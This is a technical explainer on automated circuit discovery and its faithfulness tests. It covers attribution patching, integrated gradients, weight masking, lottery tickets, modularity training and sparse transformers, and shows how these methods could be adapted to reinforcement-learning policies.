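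EAP nevertheless matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is surprising because ACDC measures the true effects that EAP only approximates. A rough ranking may be enough to pick out the important edges. The hand-found circuits may also have been a poor standard for comparison, since both teams warn that they contain errors. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, to discard most of the network with little compute, and then running ACDC on what is left.

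EAP fails outright when the gradient is zero. Suppose a network's output is

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1, the output is 1 when either is on and 0 when both are off. When both are on, the ReLU receives −1 and the output is flat, so both gradients are zero. EAP gives both components a score of zero, although together they determine the output.

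Hanna and colleagues fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs matter to a network. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $N$ points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{N}(x - x')\right)$$

For a language model, $x$ and $x'$ here are the vectors that represent the two sentences, so the network runs on weighted averages of them. Five steps were enough in practice. If $x$ and $y$ in the OR gate both rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the gradient is 1 after each of the first two steps and 0 after each of the other three. Each component then has an average gradient of 0.4, so the circuit includes both.

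EAP-IG misses some backups. In the example with $\max(a, b)$, if both neurons rise in proportion, $b$ is smaller than $a$ at every step, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is always zero. EAP-IG therefore returns $\{a\}$, as plain EAP does.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and full activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were always at least as faithful as EAP's, and clearly more faithful on some tasks. Circuits from full activation patching were sometimes more faithful than either. They also found that a circuit can contain most of the components of a hand-found circuit without being faithful. This weakens the evaluation by Syed and colleagues, who judged EAP by comparing its circuits with hand-found ones.

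Relevance patching (RelP) changes the gradient instead of averaging it as EAP-IG does. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass distributes the full output score across the components of each layer in turn, according to their contributions. *RelP* (2025) reports that on the indirect-object task in eight language models, RelP scores match true patching effects more closely than attribution patching scores do, especially for MLP outputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap only weakly, so the choice of method affects which circuit is found.

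The savings from gradients are very large. For one batch of input pairs in GPT-2 small, the costs are roughly as follows.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching on every edge | about 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC | one per edge tested | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |

ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The computation it needs should therefore grow much more slowly than exponentially with the number of components, although Syed and colleagues write that the growth is exponential.

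### A learned search

ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to prune GPT-2 small, to find out whether the search could improve with experience. The agent only carries out the search, so the network being studied is still a language model.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first cuts the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The agent then removes edges in batches of 1, 3, 10 or 30, over at most 150 actions, and its reward favours small circuits that stay faithful. It trained on twelve behaviours at once, four variants each of the indirect-object task, the task with the years and the Python task. Khadka then tested it on seven behaviours that were not in its training, including making verbs agree with their subjects, completing acronyms and answering multiple-choice questions.

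The trained agent found usable circuits for the new behaviours without further training, and a short extra training run on each behaviour improved them. For a simple kind of syllogism, the extra training cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290 and raised its faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.92. To check that the earlier training was responsible, Khadka also trained agents from scratch on each new behaviour, for more than twice as long but otherwise in the same way. These agents' circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times larger and usually had similar or lower faithfulness.

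Between 30% and 50% of the edges the agent kept had EAP-IG scores too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka checked.

As a practical tool, though, it loses to the older methods. ACDC found smaller circuits at the target faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours:

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | Agent edges |
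|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years | 84 | 4,383 | 464 |
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 |
| Acronyms (new) | 103 | 3,401 | 445 |
| Verb agreement (new) | 163 | 6,590 | 440 |
| Multiple choice (new) | 217 | 9,599 | 700 |

The agent needs about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, while ACDC averaged about 8,300 over the ten behaviours. But training the agent took about 600,000 passes, so it would have to search for circuits for more than a hundred behaviours before its total fell below ACDC's. The extra run on each new behaviour takes about 40,000 passes. The agent's figures in the table for new behaviours include that run, so finding those smaller circuits would always take more passes than using ACDC.

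The agent transfers a way of searching, which Khadka describes as a general pruning skill. The agent's inputs support that reading. They include each edge's score, the layers it connects and the kinds of component at its ends, but not a head's number within its layer, so the agent could not simply carry a list of heads from one behaviour to the next. The agent succeeded on acronyms, but GPT-2 small could still use an entirely separate circuit for them. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed a pool of about 16,000 edges, far too many for the agent to handle.

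### Adapting the search to a policy

The metric is the easiest part to adapt. The difference between the logits or Q-values of two actions comes from a single forward pass and has a gradient, so all the methods above apply.

Where no two actions form a natural contrast, the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the full and patched policies is an alternative. Suppose a robot's policy outputs a mean action $\mu$ and samples around it with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If patching moves the mean to $\mu'$, the divergence is

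$$\frac{\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which is just the squared distance between the two mean actions, rescaled. KL divergence rules out plain EAP, however. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been changed, so every gradient there is zero. EAP-IG avoids the problem by measuring gradients at other points.

The corrupted observation should be one that the agent could meet, because activations from an impossible scene may disrupt the policy for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues note a similar problem in language models, where overwriting a component's activations with zeros can break the model even when the component is unimportant. In MiniGrid, switching the request from red to blue gives a legal state, but setting all four colour inputs to zero does not, because no task has an empty request. To move an object, it is safer to change the simulator's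 state and generate a new observation than to edit the old one. Even when both observations are legal, EAP-IG also uses inputs between them that the agent could not meet. Halfway between a red request and a blue one, for example, the agent receives 0.5 for each colour, which it never saw in training.

If an agent has memory, the analyst has to corrupt its earlier observations as well as its current one. For the agent that has to match a lock to its key, she runs two episodes from the start, one with a blue key and one with a green key, and forces the same actions in both so that their steps line up. She can then copy memory components from one episode into the other at different steps to see which components hold the key's colour, and when. Each component at each time step is a separate node, so 1,000 components over 50 steps give 50,000 nodes. A patch at step 10 also affects every later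 step through the memory, unless she uses path patching to confine it.

Return is harder to use because it depends on a whole episode of sampled actions. The network outputs action probabilities, but the environment receives a single action sampled from them, and gradients can't pass through the sampling step. The standard solution in reinforcement learning, called the score-function or policy-gradient estimator, also works for circuits.

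Give each component $j$ a dial $z_j$ between 0 and 1, which sets its activation to $z_j$ times the clean value plus $1 - z_j$ times the corrupted value. Let $J(z)$ be the average return of the policy $\pi_z$ with the dials at $z$. Then

$$\nabla_z J(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \sum_t \nabla_z \log \pi_z(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) \right]$$

where $R$ is the return of a sampled episode, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the observations so far. The formula contains nothing about how the environment works, because the dials change only the probabilities of the agent's actions. The environment's response to a given action stays the same.

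In a minimal case, an agent makes one choice, turns left with probability 0.8, and earns 1 for left and 0 for right. The expected return increases with the logit of "left" at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. A single sampled episode gives an estimate of this rate, which is 0.2 if the agent turns left and 0 if it turns right. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 0.16, which matches the true rate.

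To search for a circuit this way, the analyst moves all the dials from 0 to 1 together in a few steps, samples new episodes at each step and averages the gradients, much as EAP-IG does. At every moment of an episode, she needs a corrupted version of the agent's current observation. In the fetching task, this is the same view with a different colour requested, which is easy to produce. With enough steps and episodes, the scores add up to the difference in return between the intact policy and the fully corrupted one.

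The method takes 25,000 backward passes and about 50,000 forward passes for 100 episodes of 50 steps at each of five settings. That is far more than EAP needs for a logit difference, but patching 1,000 components one at a time, with 100 episodes each, would take five million forward passes.

The method's main weakness is noise. The estimator multiplies the return of the whole episode by the gradient for every action, including actions that made no difference, and in a long episode one early change can alter everything that follows. The estimates may then be too noisy to rank components. The method also needs a policy that is partly random. The agent that Liu and colleagues studied always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its actions do not change smoothly as the dials move. An analyst could make it sample actions with probabilities based on the Q-values, but would then be studying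 the circuit of a slightly different agent.

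## How is a subnetwork found by masking weights or by training for sparsity?

With small policies, researchers often delete individual weights instead of patching, and check whether the remaining subnetwork still behaves like the original. Patching overwrites the network's activations and leaves its weights unchanged.

One reason to work with weights is that many policies have no attention heads. Liu and colleagues note that automated circuit discovery mostly prunes connections between large components, such as heads and MLP blocks, and so does not carry over directly to simpler networks. Weights are also finer units than neurons. A fully connected policy with 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 4 outputs has only 128 hidden neurons, many of which may have several functions. The same policy has 4,864 weights, and setting one to zero removes only one connection.

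A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, and a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, applies the same weights at every step. Unlike patching, masking weights therefore doesn't require a separate node for each step of an episode, but the mask doesn't show when in the episode a weight matters.

### Learning which weights to keep

The weights $w_i$ stay frozen at their trained values. Each weight gets a logit $l_i$, which is a number that training can adjust, and a mask value $m_i$:

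$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(l_i) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

A weight therefore stays if its logit is above zero. The masked network uses $m_i w_i$ in place of $w_i$. Liu and colleagues, who leave all the biases in place, train the logits to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - Q_{\text{masked}}(s,a)\right)^2\right] + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

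The squared difference measures how far the masked network's Q-values are from the original ones. The sum penalises every weight that stays, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The difficulty is that $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard 0 or 1 in the forward pass but computes gradients as if the mask were the smooth function $\sigma(l_i)$. In code, the masked weight is

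$$\tilde w_i = w_i \left( [\,m_i - \sigma(l_i)\,]_{\text{stop}} + \sigma(l_i) \right)$$

where the backward pass treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant. The two $\sigma$ terms cancel in the forward pass and leave $w_i m_i$. In the backward pass only the last term has a gradient.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of the mismatch with respect to $\tilde w_i$, the gradient for the logit works out as

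$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} = \sigma(l_i)\left(1-\sigma(l_i)\right)\left(w_i\, g_i + \lambda\right)$$

so the logit rises when $-w_i g_i$ is greater than $\lambda$. The quantity $-w_i g_i$ is a linear estimate of how much the mismatch would grow if the weight were gone. This is the same estimate that attribution patching makes for an activation, except that mask training recomputes it at every step, on the network as pruned so far.

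Take a weight of 0.8 that feeds straight into a Q-value. Its logit is −0.1, so it is currently switched off. In the sampled state its input is 1, and without it the Q-value is too low by 0.8. The gradient $g$ is then −2 × 0.8 × 1, or −1.6. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the gradient for the logit is

$$0.249 \times (0.8 \times (-1.6) + 0.1) = -0.294$$

With a learning rate of 1, the logit rises to 0.194 and the mask includes the weight again. The mismatch is now zero, so only the penalty changes the logit, lowering it by about 0.025 per step. After eight steps the mask removes the weight again, until the mismatch brings it back. A weight near the threshold can therefore switch in and out of the mask repeatedly, and the final mask may depend on when training stops.

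### "Minimal" depends on a setting

Suppose a policy has four such weights: 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each gets an input of 1 in a different state, and the analyst averages the mismatch over the four states. Removing a weight $w$ then adds $w^2/4$ to the mismatch. The results below assume that training finds the best mask and that each weight kept adds the full penalty $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Weights kept | Mean squared error |
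|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0525 |
| 0.2 | none | 0.2125 |

Each of these subnetworks is the best one for its $\lambda$, so calling one "the minimal subnetwork" means little without giving $\lambda$ or the error it allows.

The same $\lambda$ can also produce different levels of sparsity in different environments. If one environment's rewards are ten times larger, its Q-values are too, and the squared mismatch is a hundred times larger. More weights then survive, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. It is safer to limit how much performance the subnetwork may lose and look for the smallest one within that limit.

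### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its environment and keeps its memory in a recurrent network. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) studied how it remembers in MiniGrid's Switching Memory task. This is presumably a variant of the standard MiniGrid memory task, in which the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end.

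They learned masks over DreamerV3's frozen weights and found subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the parameters. Liu and colleagues kept 87% of the weights in their MiniGrid network and 67% in their underwater one. The gap may arise because a large network has far more weights to spare on a small task, or because the two studies didn't push equally hard for sparsity, so it doesn't show that DreamerV3 is organised more neatly.

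The subnetworks emerged early in training, and using them as masks on undertrained models made those models better at the task. One explanation is that the right computation was already there, and the mask removed weights that interfered with it. But the mask could also have supplied part of the solution. Choosing which 16,000 of 10 million weights to keep takes about 170,000 bits of information, which leaves a lot of room to encode a behaviour. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with *random* weights perform well on vision tasks. A good control would be to apply the DreamerV3 masks to a randomly initialised agent. If they helped as much there, early emergence would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

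Sobotka and colleagues also used the subnetworks to edit the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%. This is better evidence that the selected weights control the behaviour, because an edit changes what the agent does rather than only preserving it. How much better depends on how often the same edit succeeds on the same number of other weights.

### Lottery tickets

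A masked subnetwork keeps its trained weights, so it is part of the network the analyst is explaining, unlike a lottery ticket, which researchers retrain after pruning. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task about as well as the full network when trained on their own.

Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages*, found such tickets in reinforcement learning. On three simple control games, pruned networks that restarted from their original initial weights beat randomly chosen networks of the same size. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then asked what makes a ticket work. They repeated three steps:

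1. Train the agent.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the rest to their values from before training.

After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain.

To separate the effect of the mask from that of the initial weights, Vischer and colleagues kept the mask but shuffled the surviving initial weights within each layer. This made little difference in most fully connected agents. When they shuffled the mask as well, performance fell after much less pruning. Convolutional agents depended more on their initial weights. Much of a ticket's success therefore comes from the choice of connections, at least in fully connected policies. This gives some support to the idea that a mask alone can help an undertrained agent.

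The masks also showed which parts of the observation an agent does not need. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, pruning removed the cart's position and velocity and left only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, only the two angular velocities remained. In a simplified Space Invaders, the mask kept information about an enemy bullet only when the bullet was one step from hitting the agent. A simulated walking robot needed only 11 of its 22 inputs. Vischer and colleagues confirmed some of these results by training new agents on the reduced inputs alone, and the agents still learned.

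These findings are more about the task than about any particular trained agent. An ordinary Cart-Pole agent may well use the cart's position, even though another agent can learn without it. A ticket also has to be large enough to learn. Vischer and colleagues found that agents trained by imitating an expert could lose more weights before their performance fell than agents trained by reinforcement learning could, and concluded that exploration takes extra parameters. A subnetwork that keeps its trained weights and only has to act could be smaller.

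The scale of the initial weights also affected which subnetwork looked minimal. Some common initialisation methods give smaller weights to layers with many inputs, so removing the smallest weights prunes those layers more heavily. In the low-dimensional control tasks, pruning removed irrelevant inputs more reliably when the input layer's initial weights were scaled down by a factor of ten.

### Training a policy to come apart

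Masking is applied to a network as it is, even if its parts are entangled. The alternative is to train the network so that its parts separate. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* for agents in two- and three-dimensional MiniGrid environments, and found separate modules for movement along different axes.

An earlier version of the work, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), sets out the two-dimensional case in detail. The agent has to reach a goal on a 4×4 grid while three balls move at random. It receives eight numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the goal and the balls relative to itself, and it can move left, right, up or down. Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position $p$ in space and added a penalty to the training loss:

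$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc} \sum_{l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert p_i^{\,l-1} - p_j^{\,l} \right\rVert \left| w_{ij}^{\,l} \right|$$

The algorithm penalises a connection between distant neurons more than an equally strong connection between close ones. At regular intervals, it also takes the ten neurons with the largest total weights in each hidden layer and tries swapping each with every other neuron in its layer. It makes the swap that lowers the penalty most, if any does. Neurons that work together therefore end up near each other, and long connections between groups weaken.

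As $\lambda_{cc}$ increased, the network split into one part for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement, although the first layer of weights still mixed the two. To measure the separation, the researchers used a standard score from network science:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of $i$'s connections, and $m$ is the total strength of all connections in the network. The last factor is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ adjusts how large the groups tend to be. The score is high when connections within groups are stronger than chance would predict. When $\gamma$ is 1, two equal groups with no connections between them score 0.5. Agents trained without the penalty scored 0.12 on average,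 while agents that scored about 0.4 or more had two visibly separate modules.

The Louvain algorithm, which searches for the grouping with the highest $Q$, split the network into more than the two visible modules. The researchers suspected that Louvain fails because neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other. Splitting the neurons by the second eigenvector of the connection matrix recovered the two modules. The later paper extends Louvain with a measure called correlation alignment.

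To check what each module did, Soligo and colleagues set all its weights and biases to −5. With one module disabled, the agent never moved left or right, and its return fell from 0.69 to 0.15. With the other disabled, it never moved up or down, and its return fell to 0.18. If a module includes the output neurons for its own two actions, large negative weights would probably suppress those actions whatever the hidden neurons compute, so the missing actions are weaker evidence than the failure rate. About 9% of moves ended in failure before a module was disabled and 8% after, so the remaining module still seemed to steer around the balls without the other.

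The separation lowered the return by about 14% when modules first appeared in some of the ten training seeds, and by about 21% once they appeared in all of them. However, Soligo and colleagues could then delete 85% of the parameters without any further loss, compared with 10% for an ordinary agent. They also used the modules to discover that one agent had learned an incorrect proxy for its task, and then changed its inputs slightly so that it learned the real task.

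### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then learned a mask for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. The mask covered nodes (single neurons and channels) instead of weights, and it replaced each deleted node's activation with that node's average. Otherwise the method resembles the one for policies, with a hard threshold, an approximate gradient and a penalty on size. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) model that predicted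 text equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

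Drori trained smaller models of the same kind on children's stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits. But the learned masks could also find circuits that the model doesn't use. In one test, Drori trained a mask for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

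Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori learned the masks only on sentences with one male and one female name, where matching the gender of the first name works as well as taking the opposite of the second. One model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the mask search on this model 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found only the rule about the second name, which is always wrong when the genders match.

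Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. Masks over a policy's weights also use zeros, so the subnetworks they find could be less faithful for the same reason.

### Do sparse networks resemble ordinary ones?

One objection to training for sparsity is that the result may explain only networks trained that way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up to Gao and colleagues' work, gives this objection some support. It found that many single nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, which is not true of dense models.

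Gao and colleagues see sparse models partly as simplified examples to study, and think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share common circuit patterns. One of their two main pieces of evidence comes from a circuit that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and long lists did make the sparse model close nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is some evidence of a shared circuit, since nothing in training linked the models, but different mechanisms can also produce the same mistake.

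The other evidence comes from bridges, which are learned maps that translate a dense model's activations into those of a sparse model and back. The researchers trained a sparse model, together with its bridges, to match an existing dense one. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Bridges may help to explain a particular dense model, but they cannot show that sparse and dense networks converge on their own, because these two were trained to match.

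Sparse language models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a special model a downside that the team accepts for the sake of clean circuits. Small policies need much less computation, and Soligo and colleagues' method added only 23% to a training time of two to three minutes. But their agents also got less reward than ordinary ones, and without the penalty the two modules did not visibly form. Their results show that a policy can handle the two axes separately, but not that ordinary policies do.

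## How can one tell whether a circuit explains the policy's behaviour?

A search can return a circuit that the network doesn't use. For example, Drori's mask search found about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task. An analyst therefore has to test a circuit on inputs that weren't used in the search, and with measures besides the score that the search optimised.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits in transformers. In two of the transformers, a compiler had written the weights from a known program, so the researchers knew the right answer. These two circuits passed all three of the strictest tests. The other four, which earlier researchers had found in trained language models, did less well:

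| Circuit | Performs like the full model | Removing it removes all information about the task | Has no unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | no | yes | yes |
| Python documentation | no | no | yes |
| Indirect object | no | no | no |
| Comparing years | no | no | no |

### Sufficiency

Shi and colleagues compared a circuit with the full model by checking which scored higher on each input. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half the inputs, and the test allowed anything between 40% and 60%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores 0.001 lower on every input fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes. A pass is also weak evidence if there are few inputs, because it only means the test found no difference. The researchers did not measure how often the test misses a real difference.

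They also ran a more lenient test, which at their settings requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The induction and Python circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the other two passed even against random circuits with 90%. But even random circuits that large can be easy to beat, because they may leave out edges the task needs. If a task depends on 20 particular edges, a circuit that keeps each edge with a probability of 90% has only a 12% chance of including them all.

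Sufficiency can't show that the network normally works the way the circuit does. Many of the circuits Drori found followed a rule about the second name in a sentence, although the model itself relied mainly on the first name. The same problem could arise with the fetching agent. If the red object is always the nearest one in the test rooms, a circuit that steers the agent to the nearest object will look sufficient. The analyst should include rooms where the red object isn't the nearest.

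### Necessity against a matched control

Removing a large part of a network usually does some damage, whatever that part does. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type. If $C$ is the circuit and $R$ is the random set, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } C}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

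Suppose the fetching agent scores 0.90 intact, 0.30 without the circuit and 0.75 without the random set. The circuit's necessity is then (0.75 − 0.30)/0.90, or 0.50. If the drop were measured from the intact score instead of the control score, necessity would be 0.67.

The random set has to match the circuit's component types because a circuit may contain an unusual mixture. In one Llama model, MLP blocks were about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set of the same size would consist almost entirely of attention heads. If removing an MLP block does more damage than removing a head, the circuit would seem necessary just because it contains more MLP blocks. An analyst can match the number of channels in each layer of a convolutional policy, and match memory units with memory units in a recurrent policy.

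In five language models, circuits for a Boolean logic task contained mostly the same components from one example to the next, but removing those components did little more damage than removing a random set as a control. Without that control, the overlap might have suggested that the components were important.

In their strict test, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's scores still varied with the full model's scores from one input to the next. A circuit fails if they do. Three of the four circuits from trained models failed, so some information about the task remained outside them. Backup components could cause such a failure even if the intact network relies only on the circuit to perform the task.

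A component can also be necessary for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour. For example, disabling the layer that processes a robot's camera images would make the robot fail at every task. An analyst therefore needs a specificity test, which compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing another task's circuit.

### Minimality

To find unnecessary edges, Shi and colleagues first estimated how much removing a useless edge changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit, then removed one of the new edges, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of the two larger circuits. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing most of these random additions.

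They found that they could remove about half the edges in the circuit for comparing years, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without reducing faithfulness. In the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, possibly because some components make the correct name less likely. The Python circuit passed the test, although they could still remove a few of its edges. The random additions had almost no effect on that circuit, so an edge with even a tiny effect counted as necessary.

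Because the test removes one edge at a time, it may label two edges unnecessary when each is only a backup for the other, as in the example with $\max(a, b)$.

### Predicting the effect of a new edit

A more demanding test is to use the explanation to predict the result of an untried edit. Suppose an analyst claims that 12 neurons in the fetching agent carry the requested colour. If she requests red but copies in the activations those neurons have when the request is blue, the agent should fetch the blue object. It should also still avoid walls, because the explanation gives these neurons no role in that. She should write down both predictions before making the edit, and then make the same edit to 12 other neurons from the same layers as a control. It would count against her explanation if the agent stopped moving, or if it also fetched the blue object after the control edit.

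Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, ran a test of this kind on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Writing a word such as "orange" on a photograph can make CLIP label the photograph "orange". The researchers searched for the edges that carry this effect, using a method much like ACDC, then measured how the written word shifts the activations along those edges and subtracted that shift. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%.

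The size of that drop is not very informative, because the researchers chose to report results at the edit strength that cut successful attacks by about 90%. The small fall in accuracy on photographs without text, from 57.0% to 55.8%, matters more. When they made the same edit to an equal number of edges outside the circuit, attacks became less successful only once the model's general performance was deteriorating badly.

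A second experiment shows how much a control can change the interpretation. Adding words for weapons to captions made CLIP wrongly retrieve those captions for 11.7% of harmless images. Editing the circuits for weapons reduced this rate to about 5%. An edit of the same size to random edges reduced it to about 9%, achieving about 40% of the same improvement.

In both experiments, the researchers predicted only that errors would become rarer. Predicting a number is harder, though the formula for the position and name signals in GPT-2 small came close to the measured value when both signals were reversed.

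### The score depends on the ablation

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that small changes to the method changed this score. Overwriting the edges between components, instead of whole components, raised it substantially. When they overwrote edges only at the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit gave the correct name a larger logit advantage than the full model did. Scores fell when they overwrote with values from another input instead of averages, or overwrote at every position.

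A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the network's. Suppose the full network prefers the correct answer by 4 on one input and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and by 1. The circuit's average preference is 2/2.25, or 89%, of the network's, but the percentages for the two inputs are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave a higher score for the real circuit. That circuit's faithfulness varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide a poor match on individual inputs.

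Zero ablation can mislead because it may set a component to a value it never takes in normal use. Suppose a neuron in the fetching agent has an activation $x$ that stays between 4 and 6 in every room. A later neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - x)$ and stops the agent moving when it is active, which never happens in normal use because $x$ is always above 3. If the analyst sets $x$ to zero, the later neuron outputs 3 and the agent freezes. She may conclude that the first neuron finds red objects, when she has only triggered a response that never occurs in normal use. In a policy with memory, such a response can also affect every later step.

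Mean ablation would set $x$ to about 5 and avoid the problem. But an average can be unrealistic too. If a neuron is 1 when the object is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, the average is 0, which may never occur. Resample ablation copies the value from a different input, so each value is one that the network produces, although the combination of values may be new. Many policies use ReLU neurons, which are often exactly zero, so setting one of them to zero may be harmless, but setting 90% of them to zero at once probably isn't.

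The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled transformer in which one edge carries only the positions of the symbols, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. This explains why ACDC seemed to do poorly on compiled transformers when it patched in corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that resample ablation requires, ACDC recovered it perfectly.

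Shi and colleagues found two circuits whose removal by resample ablation did more damage than removing the entire model. This may be because replacing only some activations with their values on another sentence mixes the two sentences, whereas replacing all of them amounts to running the model normally on the other sentence. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

Repeating the main tests with a second kind of ablation is a sensible precaution. Li and Subramani first ablated with zeros, then repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

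### From single steps to whole episodes

Language-model tests usually score one prediction at a time, but a policy has to act many times in a row. Even a circuit that picks the full policy's action in 99% of states has only a 37% chance of making no departure in 100 steps ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), if departures are independent, and the chance falls quickly as episodes get longer:

| Agreement per step | No departure in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 500 steps |
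|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To match the policy for 100 steps in a row 95% of the time, the circuit would need to agree with it on about 99.95% of individual steps.

A circuit's departures from the policy may not be independent, which makes average agreement much less informative. In 100-step episodes, 99% agreement could mean that the circuit departs from the policy once in every episode, or that it departs at every step of one episode in a hundred and never in the other 99. An analyst should therefore report the share of episodes with no departure, as well as the average.

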